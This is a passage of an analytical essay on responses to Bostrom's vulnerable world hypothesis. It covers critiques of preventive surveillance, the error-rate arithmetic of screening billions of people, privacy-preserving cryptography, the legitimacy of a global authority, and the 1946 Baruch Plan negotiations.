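The Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković thinks Bostrom paid too little attention to the people who would use a black ball. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he argues that totalitarianism creates a significant share of the apocalyptic residual. He names this effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If he is right, surveillance could start a vicious circle in which oppression produces more people who want to destroy everything, and governments respond with more surveillance.

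Real cases are mixed. Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, spent three years in Egyptian prisons, but Aum Shinrikyo recruited its members in democratic Japan. By Bostrom's formula, the size of the residual also matters less than Ćirković supposes, since doubling a residual of 8,000 people raises the risk by only about 8 per cent. The number matters much more to a police force that has to catch every plotter, because twice as many plotters give it twice as many chances to miss one.

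Many terrorists don't belong to the residual because they want territory, the release of prisoners or a change of government, none of which would be worth much in a ruined world. Governments can sometimes bargain with such groups. People who want destruction for its own sake are probably fewer, and most of them lack the skill to use a difficult technology. A Type-1 black ball is dangerous because it would let them cause mass destruction without that skill.

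Ćirković also wants researchers to map possible technologies and their connections before anyone develops them, much as strategy games do with a "tech tree". They would mark the dangerous branches so that people could avoid them. He compares this to how a car mechanic understands a car, without knowing every part in detail but knowing what each group of parts does and which are likely to fail. A map could reveal the hidden dangers that Bostrom calls Type-0, which surveillance would miss.

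But the map itself would be dangerous. Ćirković mentions that Szilard was inspired by a 1914 novel in which H. G. Wells predicted nuclear war. This suggests that people can foresee dangerous technologies, but also that a forecast can help to bring them about. Nielsen describes a similar case, in which the bomb designer Ted Taylor told a journalist in general terms what a crude plutonium bomb would need, and a physicist who read the interview then worked out the design. A public map of black balls would help the people it was meant to stop, and a secret one would give its owners a list of weapons that nobody else knew about.

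### Collapse without a plotter

Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, describes a danger that involves no black ball. He argues that harmless inventions could bring down civilization if enough of them pile up, because new technologies tend to be more efficient but less robust than the old ones, and increasingly depend on one another. If a system needs all of its N parts, and the parts fail independently with probabilities F₁, F₂ and so on, the chance that the system fails is

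1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − F_N).

If a system has 100 parts and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 63 per cent. The weak points can be hard to see. After the 2011 tsunami, carmakers discovered that their various suppliers of metallic paint all bought pigment from one Japanese factory, which had shut down. Firms also spend too little on backups, because they do not pay for the harm their failure does to others. Manheim thinks such failures could lead to a general collapse if they spread from one system to the next and people could no longer return to older methods. For example, a farm that runs on satellite navigation and remote servers cannot easily go back to using horses.

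Backups help a lot if they are truly independent. If each of the 100 parts has a spare that is just as reliable, the chance of failure falls from 63 per cent to about 1 per cent. But two copies of the same program usually fail together. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world. Most services were running again within days, and the world economy recovered from the much larger shock of Covid within about a year. These cases support Manheim's claim that modern systems are fragile more than they support his hypothesis that collapse will become almost certain. He grants that the hypothesis would fail if, for example, weak points became easy to find or people became rich enough to afford plenty of spare capacity.

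Preventive policing would not reduce this danger. Manheim thinks limits on technology, global governance and research on more resilient systems would help. A worldwide surveillance network might make matters worse, because everyone's safety would depend on another complicated system that must never fail.

### Governments as the greater danger

Some defenders of open societies reject Bostrom's remedy because governments with great power over their subjects have killed far more people than terrorists have. Even the totalitarian governments that Caplan studied killed less than 15 per cent of humanity, which is Bostrom's threshold, but the Khmer Rouge killed a larger share than that of Cambodia's population.

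These critics also doubt that a surveillance state would stick to preventing disasters. It could prevent them only while it remained in power, so it would have a reason to crush its opponents, hold back inventions that might strengthen them and develop terrible weapons of its own. A government may also fail to use the power it has to solve a problem. Many governments that could tax carbon emissions subsidize fossil fuels instead.

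The historical comparison is less decisive than it looks, because no terrorist has yet had a black ball. Governments have killed more people partly because only governments had the means. But the point about incentives holds even if black balls exist, and it applies more strongly to a world government, which would have no rivals to restrain it.

The same critics would rather speed up invention, hoping that remedies will arrive before or soon after the dangers. If a dangerous invention comes ten years before its remedy at the present pace, doubling the pace of all research shortens the gap to five. But an attacker may need to use a weapon only once, while a remedy has to reach nearly everyone. Faster invention would have saved only a few days in the Covid pandemic, because scientists designed one of the main vaccines within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. Trials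 and manufacturing took much longer, and it took until late 2021 for half the world's people to get a first dose.

### Speeding up defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a more selective version in 2023. He called it "d/acc", where the "d" stands for defensive, among other things, and "acc" for acceleration. People would focus on inventions that protect without giving anyone control over those they protect, such as better vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software. This is close to Bostrom's differential technological development, but Buterin puts more emphasis on markets and on avoiding central control.

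According to Nielsen, neither Buterin nor Bostrom has worked out how to make protective inventions profitable. Clean air in a railway station protects thousands of people who didn't pay for the filter, so companies supply less of it than the public needs. Nielsen suggests taxing technologies for the harm they do to others, as a carbon tax does, perhaps including an "AI danger tax". Such a tax works best when the harm is visible early and easy to measure, and it is hard to see how a tax office could set the right rate for an invention that does no harm until someone uses it to kill a billion people.

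Defence also works much better against some weapons than others. Filters and vaccines can stop a germ, but nothing comparable protects a city from a nuclear explosion inside it. Between states, a defence can encourage attack. A missile shield too weak to stop a full strike might still stop the few missiles an enemy had left after a surprise attack, which would make it safer to strike first. The table compares these alternatives using Bostrom's four types of vulnerability and Manheim's concept of fragility.

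| Alternative | Where it would help | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping dangerous technologies | Type-0 (hidden dangers); Type-1 (easy mass destruction) if everyone leaves the invention alone | Type-2a and Type-2b, where people know the danger but have reasons to act anyway |
| Preventing radicalization | Type-1, slightly | The other types and fragility |
| More resilient systems | Fragility, and recovery from disasters that leave enough survivors | The causes of all four types |
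| Faster invention of every kind | Dangers with a remedy that people can deploy quickly | Type-0; Type-2a (incentives to attack); may increase fragility |
| Defensive technology | Type-1 where defence is cheap; Type-2b (many small harms) through inventions such as clean energy | Type-1 where attackers keep the advantage; Type-2a, which some defences make worse |

None of these would stop a weapon that almost anyone could make and nobody could defend against. Surveillance is meant for that case.

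### Finding 8,000 people among 8 billion

If at least one person in a million belongs to the residual, as Bostrom suggests, a world of 8 billion people has at least 8,000 potential plotters. Suppose a detector flags 99 per cent of them and only 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 7,920 plotters and about 8 million innocent people. Because innocent people are so much more common, only about one flagged person in a thousand would be a plotter.

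Further tests can help enormously. The table shows what would happen if the authorities kept investigating only the people who had failed every test so far, and if each new test were as accurate as the first and its errors were unrelated to those of the earlier tests.

| Tests failed | Innocent people still suspected | Plotters still suspected | Plotters cleared by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000,000 | 7,920 | 80 |
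| 2 | 8,000 | 7,841 | 159 |
| 3 | 8 | 7,762 | 238 |

After three tests almost every remaining suspect is guilty, but the number of plotters who have slipped through has tripled. It is also much too generous to assume that the tests make unrelated mistakes. An amateur chemist flagged by one program will probably be flagged by the next for the same reason. If the second test cleared only 90 per cent of the innocent people flagged by the first, 800,000 would remain, or about a hundred for every plotter. Bostrom thought a frightened public might support locking up every suspect at that ratio.

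A false alarm does not have to lead to prison. Bostrom mentions milder responses, such as keeping suspects away from certain equipment or making only people on a watch list wear the tags. If a false alarm delays a student's order of chemicals by a week, the student loses little. But a watch list leaves out any plotters whom the first test missed.

These figures are for a single round of screening. If the system judged everyone afresh each day with the same error rate, it would raise about 8 million false alarms daily, and an ordinary person would have about a 31 per cent chance of being wrongly flagged at least once in a year. The workload would still be manageable. At ten minutes per alarm, about 167,000 officers working eight-hour days could review them all. In 1989 the Stasi, the East German secret police, employed about 91,000 people full time to watch a country of 16 million. At that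 rate, watching the whole world would take about 45 million people. The system would need far fewer because AI can now transcribe speech, describe camera footage and search years of messages, so people need to review only what it flags.

The officers would have trouble staying alert, however. If only 80 of the 8,000 plotters were preparing an attack on any given day, an officer who reviewed 48 alarms a day would see a real plot about once in eight years. After thousands of false alarms, the officer could easily dismiss it.

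Bostrom's panels of 100 random citizens could filter out many false alarms. If ten votes were enough to forward a recording, and each citizen had a 5 per cent chance of suspecting an innocent person and a 20 per cent chance of recognizing a real plot, the panels would forward about 3 per cent of the false alarms and 99.8 per cent of the plots. But 8 million alarms a day would need 800 million viewings, so everyone on Earth would have to serve about once every ten days. The citizens would also share prejudices, and an innocent person from an unpopular minority might look suspicious to far more than 5 per cent of them.

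### What "virtually perfect" would require

Bostrom's standard for stopping a germ that one person could use to kill billions is "virtually perfect reliability". Suppose that each of the 8,000 plotters tries once and that a single success would be enough. A system with a 99 per cent chance of stopping each attempt would let 80 through on average. With a 99.99 per cent chance of stopping each attempt, it would have about a 45 per cent chance of stopping them all. To raise that to 99 per cent, the system could miss no more than about one attempt in 800,000.

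Surveillance would work better against a weapon that destroyed one city at a time. If 80 plotters evaded it and each killed a million people, 80 million people would die, or 1 per cent of humanity. That is more than the Second World War killed by most estimates, but far below Bostrom's threshold. Surveillance is therefore least reliable against the single deadly germ, which is also the case he uses to argue that no country could be allowed to opt out.

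Whether a system could miss only one plot in 800,000 depends largely on how long a plot takes, how visible the preparations are and how much they resemble legal activities. Bostrom raises these questions but can't answer them for an unknown weapon. If a plot took 30 days and the system had an independent 40 per cent chance of noticing it each day, it would miss only about one in 4.5 million. If a plot took an afternoon, the system would have only one chance to notice it. Even a long plot is hard to stop if the plotter finds a blind spot, because the same blind spot may hide the plot every day. If one plotter in a thousand found one, eight would succeed.

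In 2019 Bostrom thought that a state making full use of existing technology could already deal with a considerable share of Type-1 vulnerabilities. Advances in AI have strengthened that claim for plots that leave many clues, but a state able to watch everyone could still miss too many plotters. They would study the system and change their behaviour to avoid it. There have also been far too few real attacks to measure an error rate of one in 800,000.

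### Surveillance that reveals less

A surveillance system could threaten liberty less if its operators learned very little. Airport scanners work somewhat like this, since security staff have to open only the bags that look suspicious. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) sets out a general framework for such arrangements. The framework starts from the copy problem, the paper's term for losing control over what a recipient does with shared information. The problem is worse because people often have to hand over a whole file to prove one fact in it, and because anyone who supervises the recipient might also misuse the file.

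Their framework has five parts. A government that wanted to check orders for made-to-order DNA could apply them as follows:

- **Input privacy** lets a computer check an order without anyone reading it. OpenMined's *Lessons from Our Privacy Opportunity* compares this to a sealed envelope, which postal workers can deliver without seeing the letter.
- **Output privacy** prevents officials from working backwards from the result to learn other things about the customer.
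- **Input verification** shows that the order is genuine.
- **Output verification** shows that the computer ran the agreed check correctly.
- **Flow governance** settles who may change the rules.

Cryptography can do much of this already. Suppose three agencies want to know how much of a dangerous chemical a country's laboratories bought in total, without learning what any one laboratory bought. A laboratory that bought 7 kilograms splits that number into three random-looking parts, such as 52, −81 and 36, and sends one part to each agency. Every other laboratory does the same. Each agency adds up the parts it receives and publishes only its total. These three totals add up to the country's purchases, but no agency can work out any laboratory's figure unless all three combine their records. Similar methods let police find a phone number that appears on lists from several crime scenes without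 seeing the other numbers.

These guarantees apply only to the calculation. Encryption does not protect what someone types if their necklace camera can see the keyboard, and it cannot show that the government is looking for the right things. In 2021 Apple announced a system that would compare photographs being uploaded to its online storage with a database of known images of child abuse. Cryptography would have kept Apple from learning about any matches until an account had about 30 of them. Critics objected that governments could demand that Apple add other pictures, such as political cartoons, to the database. The cryptography would have worked just as well for those pictures. Apple dropped the plan in 2022.

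Nielsen is more hopeful. He wants researchers to try to design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would suppress catastrophic risks while protecting liberties at least as well as they are protected today. He notes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about a typical citizen, yet such companies seem to have done surprisingly little harm to individuals. He also thinks surveillance could be much improved, because most surveillance agencies have had little outside oversight and no effective competition. But unlike Apple, a world government could arrest people, and they would have no rival to switch to.

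Dividing control among several keyholders would help against a corrupt official. Suppose a search needs the consent of five keyholders out of seven, and each has a 10 per cent chance of giving in to improper pressure. If they decide independently, the chance that at least five give in is about 1 in 5,700. If one government can threaten all seven at once, the chance may be close to 10 per cent. The same rule interferes with proper searches. If each keyholder independently has a 10 per cent chance of being unreachable or refusing in an emergency, about 2.6 per cent of urgent searches will fail, which is too many for a system that can miss no more than one plot in 800,000.

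The keyholders also protect people only while the government respects their role. A ruler who controls the police can replace the keyholders or order engineers to build a new system without them. Cryptography could let everyone see that the rules had changed, but it could not force the ruler to restore them.

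## Who could legitimately authorize a global authority?

Somebody has to appoint the keyholders of a surveillance system, just as somebody has to give a world government its powers. Whether anyone has the right to do this is a separate question from whether people would accept the result, although political scientists use the word "legitimacy" for both. Surveys can measure acceptance, but they can't settle whether an authority has the right to rule. A dictator may be popular without having that right, for example, and a court may have the right to free a defendant whom most of the public wants in prison.

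Writers have offered four grounds for a right to rule the whole world: the consent of states, a democratic voice for everyone affected, good results, and necessity in an emergency.

### A state that refuses to install the cameras

Suppose a new technique lets one person make a germ that could kill billions. Nearly every government adopts monitoring like Bostrom's "freedom tags", but one democracy of ten million people refuses because its constitution protects privacy. Even if such a state otherwise governs itself well, Bostrom calls it "a delinquent member of the international community" because it endangers everyone else.

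Europe has had a mild version of this dispute. In 2006 a European Union directive required member states to make telephone and internet companies keep records of everyone's communications for at least six months, to help the police investigate serious crime. Germany's constitutional court struck down the German version in 2010, and two years later the European Commission took Germany to court and asked for daily fines. In 2014 the Union's highest court annulled the directive because it violated the right to privacy. A court enforcing a strict constitution can therefore catch a mistake that many governments are making at once. But Europe could safely take eight years to settle the dispute because missing phone records could not have killed a billion people.

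Bostrom's comparison with a failed state is also unfair in one respect. Unlike a failed state, this one can control its territory, and its people have decided how far the police may go. It might be willing to reduce the danger by other means, such as screening DNA orders. Bostrom would accept any mechanism that prevented misuse with near-perfect reliability, but the two sides would still have to agree on whether one existed and who should judge it.

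### Consent of states

A treaty normally binds only the states that join it, so on this ground nobody may force the refusing state to install anything. But that state may already have consented indirectly by joining the United Nations, whose members promise to carry out the Security Council's binding decisions. In 2004 the Council used this power to require every state to adopt laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. It could in principle demand monitoring in the same way, although a permanent member with the same constitution could veto the demand.

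State consent is also a poor substitute for the consent of people, because a dictator can commit millions who had no say. State consent means little, too, if the state cannot realistically refuse. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty is void if a state signed it because of an unlawful threat of force. By that standard, a treaty the Soviet Union signed under the ultimatum Russell favoured would have been void.

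### A vote for everyone affected

Wendt's view that power should answer to the people it affects leads to a different result. Everyone who could die in an epidemic from the refusing state would have a vote on monitoring, and that state's ten million people would almost certainly be outvoted.

Democracies do not let majorities decide everything. Many national constitutions protect privacy or religion from majorities, and a democratic world constitution might do the same. A global vote to impose surveillance on a state that refuses it would also give equal weight to very different stakes. The people of that state would have to live every day under cameras they find intolerable, while each person elsewhere would avoid a small additional chance of dying.

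### Good results

An authority might instead earn its right to rule by what it achieves. On this view, the refusing state should give way if monitoring its people would save enough lives.

Suppose one person in a million is a potential plotter, so that the refusing state has about 10 of the world's 8,000, and its ordinary police stop nine of them. If monitoring in other countries misses one plotter in a hundred, about 80 will succeed there, and the refusal adds only one more. If monitoring misses one in 800,000, only about 0.01 are expected to succeed elsewhere, and nearly all the remaining danger comes from the refusing state. So the complaint against that state is compelling only if everyone else's system is almost perfect, which nobody has shown to be possible. Plotters from elsewhere might move there, which would strengthen the complaint. But forcing cameras on an unwilling people might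 create new plotters, as Ćirković fears.

The authority's results would also be hard to judge, because nobody can observe the disasters it prevented. It would largely be evaluating its own performance.

### Necessity in an emergency

If someone in the refusing state were about to release the germ, few people would insist on waiting for a treaty or a vote. Even a solution imposed by a dominant superpower would satisfy Bostrom's argument. But an emergency justifies breaking the rules only while it lasts, and this one would never end, because people might misuse the germ for as long as anyone knew how to make it.

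Cremer and Kemp (2021) use the term "Stomp Reflex" for governments' habit of using emergency powers to reassert their authority. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the September 11 attacks, and much of the country's surveillance network still depends on it. *Democratising Risk* also cites a study of natural disasters which found that more people died where governments used more emergency powers, even after accounting for the disaster's severity. This finding is only suggestive, because a badly prepared government may both lose more lives and use more emergency powers.

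Someone also has to decide that there is an emergency. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq on the grounds that it had weapons of mass destruction, but searchers found no stockpiles. If the rule let every government judge for itself when necessity justified force, only strong states could use it.

### Who speaks for humanity?

In *Existential Security*, Sears (2020) proposes a framework for security policy centered on the survival of humanity. Hobson and Corry (2023) reply in *Existential security* that such a framework could extend the power of whoever claims to speak for humanity. They draw on securitization theory, which studies how leaders win support for exceptional measures by presenting an issue as a threat to survival.

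National leaders have usually done this in response to a particular enemy. Hobson and Corry point out that a risk is vaguer and more distant than a threat, so measures against it can spread into every part of life. They also recall that people who spoke for humanity in the past often excluded those they considered savages. Like Wendt, they refer to Carl Schmitt's account of sovereignty, but they draw almost the opposite lesson. Wendt wanted the world as a whole to decide who counts as an enemy. Hobson and Corry see a danger that a "global security elite" would decide instead, within the existing hierarchy of states. They ask whether this might serve "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity".

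The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives some support to this worry. Most of its members have to accept inspections and may not build nuclear weapons, while five may keep theirs for now. Those five are also the permanent members of the Security Council, which deals with serious violations. Nearly everyone benefits from having fewer nuclear-armed states, so the appeal to a common interest has a real basis, but the five benefit more than the rest. The refusing state could likewise believe in the danger and still want to know which country would store its citizens' recordings.

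Hobson and Corry do not propose an alternative institution. Cremer and Kemp want ordinary people to judge which risks are worth taking. They argue that the study of human extinction has depended on a small group of scholars, mostly around Oxford, Cambridge and San Francisco, who get much of their money from very rich donors. Many of these scholars regard a permanent halt to technological progress as a catastrophe comparable to extinction. Someone who disagrees may prefer banning a dangerous technology to watching everyone who might misuse it. Cremer and Kemp overstate Bostrom's position when they describe surveillance as his preferred solution, but they are right that his choice of remedies depends partly on his values.

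They propose that policies for reducing such risks should pass through deliberative assemblies and then need approval from a wider group of citizens. They argue that everyone has a stake in humanity's future, that diverse groups make better judgements than groups of similar experts, and that voters will restrain extreme measures because they would suffer the consequences. As evidence for the last claim, they note that democracies prevent famines and are less likely to go to war. The Patriot Act is evidence against that claim, since the elected US Senate passed the Act by 98 votes to 1.

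An assembly also cannot openly discuss a recipe for a deadly germ, and it may not have time to meet after someone has published one. Citizens could still decide in advance what powers officials would have in such a case and when those powers would expire. But an assembly in the refusing state would be judging a risk to people in other countries as well as its own.

### Risks that nobody agreed to

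The best reply to the critics is that if a global authority requires consent, it is hard to see why imposing a risk of global catastrophe does not. Of the 193 members of the United Nations, 184 have no nuclear weapons, and their people never agreed to the risk of famine from a nuclear war between other countries. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and none of the nuclear powers took part.

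This reply refutes the assumption that the present order is legitimate just because it exists. But it also implies that the worst offenders are the nuclear powers, whose cooperation any global authority would need. Nor does the right to complain about a danger include a right to govern the person who causes it. Someone whose neighbour keeps fireworks in the cellar may demand their removal but may not film him at home. Other states could close their borders to travellers from the refusing state or stop selling it laboratory equipment without claiming any authority over its people. They would have a stronger case for going further if such measures could not contain the germ.

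### Dahl's objection to democracy on a world scale

The American political scientist Robert Dahl doubted that a global authority could ever be democratic. In *On Democracy*, Dahl (1998) calculated that if 10,000 citizens each spoke for ten minutes, their assembly would need 208 eight-hour days. Electing representatives avoids this problem but leaves citizens with little direct influence. A member of the US House of Representatives who spent ten minutes with each of 400,000 adults would need more than twenty years. In a world parliament of 1,000 members, each would represent about six million adults, and the same meetings would take more than 300 years.

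Size alone does not rule out a world democracy, however. Each member of the US House now represents about 780,000 people, and each elected member of India's lower house about 2.7 million. A member of the world parliament would represent about 8.3 million, so the step from India to the world is proportionally no larger than that from the United States to India. Small democracies also fall short of the ideal. In a study of Vermont town meetings that Dahl cites, an average of 19 per cent of eligible voters attended and 7 per cent spoke.

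Dahl's stronger argument is about what has to happen between elections. Parties would have to compete for international office, citizens would have to follow the issues about as closely as they follow national politics, and representatives would have to control a distant bureaucracy. Dahl thought citizens already had trouble controlling foreign policy in established democracies. The European Union had elections and a parliament, but in his view political and bureaucratic elites made the important decisions by bargaining among themselves. The European Parliament has gained power since then, but only about half of eligible citizens voted in its 2024 election.

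People who lose a vote have to accept the result, and Dahl thought this would probably require a common identity that might take generations to develop. Differences in population make that acceptance harder to secure. If every person's vote counts equally, large countries can keep outvoting small ones, but giving small countries extra seats makes their citizens' votes count for more. Malta has a seat in the European Parliament for fewer than 100,000 people, while Germany has one for almost 900,000. In *Can international organizations be democratic?* (1999), Dahl concluded that an international organization "is not and probably cannot be a democracy".

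But Dahl also recognized that larger political units can often deal better with the problems that matter most to citizens. A very small say in preventing nuclear war may be worth more than a large say in a town's budget, and most people now have no say in whether another country starts a nuclear war.

### Federalism and subsidiarity

Federalists reply to Dahl that democracy has outgrown its original scale before. City-states lost their independence to nations, but many of them kept their own councils, and national democracy gave far more people a vote. Dahl considered this comparison and found it too optimistic, because he did not expect international bodies to develop the parties, public debate and common identity that democracy needs.

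A federation can reduce the problem through subsidiarity, the principle that the lowest level of government able to handle a matter should decide it. The European Union sets trade policy, for example, while its members run their own schools, and Germany leaves schools largely to its states. A world government with only a few powers would leave most public business to governments that citizens can influence more easily. But its few powers would include the use of force, where mistakes and abuses would do the most harm.

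Subsidiarity does not settle the case of the refusing state either, because the same camera records both private life and a possible weapons laboratory. One compromise is to set a required result and let each state choose the method, as European directives do. The refusing state could then rely on DNA checks and guarded laboratories if inspectors agreed that these were good enough. But if a germ required nearly perfect prevention, monitoring might be the only method that passed, and the state would have no real choice.

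The campaign group Democracy Without Borders proposes a world parliament with one chamber for governments and another for elected members, according to WFM Canada's *International Poll*. If every law needed both chambers, neither a majority of small states nor the most populous countries could dominate the rest. This requirement would also make urgent measures easier to block.

In *Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism*, Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik answer the sceptics differently, arguing that international institutions can strengthen democracy inside countries by restraining special interests, protecting individual rights and improving public debate. In the European ruling on phone records, for example, an international court protected people's privacy from their own governments. But that court has no army, and a body that controlled all the major weapons would be much harder to check.

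*La democracia cosmopolita* (2004) treats democracy as a process rather than a fixed set of rules, and argues that a system of warring states makes democracy harder within each of them. On this view, a global authority could be worth having if it made decisions about war somewhat more accountable, even if it fell far short of a national democracy. Dahl thought that calling such arrangements democratic would "rob the term of all meaning". Much of this disagreement is about the word "democratic". Both sides could accept that an institution was an improvement and still disagree about whether it had a democratic right to overrule the refusing state.

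### What people tell pollsters

Supporters and opponents of world government have tended to assume that most people would reject it. *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?* (Ghassim and Pauli, 2024) tested this assumption with online surveys of about 42,000 people in 17 countries, which together contain 54 per cent of the world's population. The surveys covered Britain in 2018; Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States in 2019; and Australia, Canada, Colombia, Egypt, France, Hungary, Indonesia, Kenya, South Korea and Turkey in 2021.

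Ghassim and Pauli randomly assigned each person to one version of the proposal. Some read only about a "world government". Others read about a democratic one, in which people worldwide would be represented through elections or other forms of participation. A third version gave the world government the right and power to deal with global issues such as climate change, poverty and peace, and left everything else to national governments. Another was both democratic and limited to global issues. In 2021 they added versions that mentioned the coronavirus pandemic instead. People answered on a six-point scale with no neutral option. The table shows the percentage who supported each version, first with every country counting equally and then weighted by population.

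| Version of world government | Countries count equally | Weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| No details | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
| Limited to global issues | 66% | 69% |
| Democratic and limited to global issues | 69% | 72% |
| Limited to global issues such as Covid (2021 only) | 64% | 69% |
| Democratic, with the Covid wording (2021 only) | 72% | 74% |

The version that was both democratic and limited to global issues won a majority in every country except the United States, where 45 per cent supported it. Support was 56 per cent in Russia, 71 per cent in China and at least 75 per cent in seven countries, including Egypt, India and Kenya. It tended to be higher in countries that were more populous, poorer, less free or less powerful. These characteristics often occur together, so with only 17 countries it is hard to tell which of them matters.

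Because participants were randomly assigned different versions, the experiment gives good evidence that describing a world government as democratic or limited makes it more popular. The overall levels of support are less certain. China and India make up about two-thirds of the population-weighted results for most versions, and only about 300 people in each country saw each version. The democratic Covid version may have scored highest partly because the 2021 survey didn't include the United States or Russia. Nearly a third of the American participants gave no answer, and the most common answer to the full proposal, when countries are weighted equally, was "somewhat support".

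These results count against the claim that public hostility makes world government impossible everywhere, but they do not show that people have authorized one. The questions did not mention taxes, soldiers or being outvoted by other countries, and someone who wants a democratic world government to reduce poverty may not want it to monitor people's homes. The support also does not seem to come from widespread anger at present institutions. Ghassim found in *Perceptions of a Global Democratic Deficit* that most people do not regard global governance as highly undemocratic.

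Later polls had similar results. Global Governance Forum's *Public Support for a World Parliament is Surprisingly Strong and Widespread* presents results from the Friedrich Ebert Foundation's 2023 survey, and WFM Canada describes a YouGov poll in which people preferred binding global decisions to voluntary agreements. Global Governance Forum and WFM Canada both favour stronger global institutions, so the wording of the poll questions is worth checking.

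Support for an idea can also disappear when people have to vote on a specific plan. In late 2004, polls found large majorities in France and the Netherlands in favour of a European constitution. The following year, 55 per cent of French voters and 62 per cent of Dutch voters rejected the one their governments had signed.

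## How a global authority could be created without provoking a war

French and Dutch voters stopped the European constitution by voting against it, but a nuclear-armed government that objected to a world authority could use force. An authority able to disarm the United States, Russia and China would have to be stronger than any of them, and each would regard it as a threat until it trusted the authority. Governments would also have reason to compete for control of it, because whoever controlled it could give orders to everyone else.

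In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz argued that states will hand power to a central agency only if it can protect them from one another. The stronger the states are, the more power the agency needs, and the more they could gain by fighting over who runs it. He concluded that the prospect of world government would be "an invitation to prepare for world civil war". A state that expected such a fight would have a reason to arm before the authority even existed.

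National governments are prizes too, and many countries regularly change theirs without a war. Losing parties usually accept defeat because they expect to keep their rights and to have another chance at the next election. If they stop expecting this, they may reject the result despite the constitution. Seven Southern states left the American union before Abraham Lincoln took office in 1861, although he had promised not to interfere with slavery where it already existed. The force of Waltz's warning therefore depends on whether states could trust promises about how the authority would treat them.

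### What the Baruch Plan proposed

Governments came closest to creating such an authority in 1946. The UN General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission in January, and on 14 June the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, presented his government's plan to it.

The plan was based on the Acheson-Lilienthal report, whose authors thought that inspection alone would not work. If states may run their own uranium plants, an inspector has to judge what each plant is really for. If only an international body may run them, any other plant is a violation. The text of Baruch's speech, in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), describes an International Atomic Development Authority with wide powers:

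- It would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and it would license and inspect the rest.
- It would control the world's uranium and thorium.
- It alone could do research on atomic explosives, so that it would know enough to recognize a secret weapons project.
- It would spread its plants and stockpiles around the world.

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines what the episode can teach about AI and other new technologies. It explains that the plants were to be spread out so that each major power would have some on its territory and none would be helpless if the system broke down. But Baruch warned that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

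### The veto and the order of disarmament

Baruch wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for any state that built a bomb, seized a plant or obstructed the Authority. He insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to veto that punishment.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, agreed that violators should be punished but refused to give up the veto. In a speech recorded in the UN *Security Council Official Records* (1947), he argued that Baruch's rule would break the Charter and treat the great powers as the most likely violators, which they were, since few other countries could have built a bomb. Gromyko did accept that the inspection body could decide some matters by majority, so the main remaining dispute about voting was over punishment.

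Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, thought the quarrel over the veto was pointless. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whether or not the Council approved, and a Council vote could not force the violator to comply. Zaidi and Dafoe agree that the veto had little strategic value. It still mattered to the Soviet government, which expected to lose every vote. An official report held by the National Library of New Zealand records a later Soviet complaint that the Authority would be a trust run by the United States through its dependable majority.

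The order of the steps was a more serious problem. The United States would keep its bombs until the system of control was working, but one of the first steps was a survey of uranium and thorium. The Soviet Union would therefore have had to reveal its resources while only the Americans had atomic bombs, and inspectors would have learned which Soviet sites to bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe call this sequence a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have abandoned the process halfway through without losing much. Wallace compared it to a card game in which the Soviet Union had two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and the Americans wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

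Gromyko's counterproposal of 19 June reversed the order. States would ban atomic weapons, destroy them within three months and punish violators under their own laws. Only the United States had any bombs, and it would have given them up in return for a promise. The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, replied that states had repeatedly broken such agreements, according to Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal*, a newspaper report from July 1946. OSTI's *international control*, a US Energy Department history, explains that the American government also wanted to keep the bomb because it was rapidly reducing its army and feared the Soviet troops in Europe. Each side was asking the other to take the first risk, the difficulty Kavka later identified in creating any state.

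The Soviet position softened a little that autumn. A scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, warned that his government seemed to oppose all verification. Documents in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that in November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. But he wanted these bodies to work within the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

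On 30 December 1946 the Atomic Energy Commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, according to a *New York Herald Tribune* article by Kihss (1946). The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it, so it never took effect. By January 1952 the Soviet government was proposing that a ban and international control begin at the same time, according to an American government summary in an archive run by the advocacy group ICAAD. This proposal was more even, but by then the Soviet Union had its own bombs and the United States was about to test a hydrogen bomb.

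### Whether any version could have succeeded

Historians disagree about whether the American offer was sincere. In *The Resurgent Idea of World Government*, Craig writes that the plan's drafters quietly intended it to fail so that the United States and the Soviet Union could continue their atomic projects. Zaidi and Dafoe find mixed motives. Baruch wanted credit for a plan of his own, protection for the United States if the Soviet Union cheated, and a larger role for private industry.

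American sincerity would have made little difference if Stalin was determined to have a bomb. He had started a crash programme in August 1945. Gromyko wrote decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up American weapons either. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) adds that Stalin was close to getting his bomb. This is an exaggeration, since the first Soviet reactor started up only five days before the commission's vote and the first test was more than two and a half years away. But Stalin had good reason to think that delay would help him.

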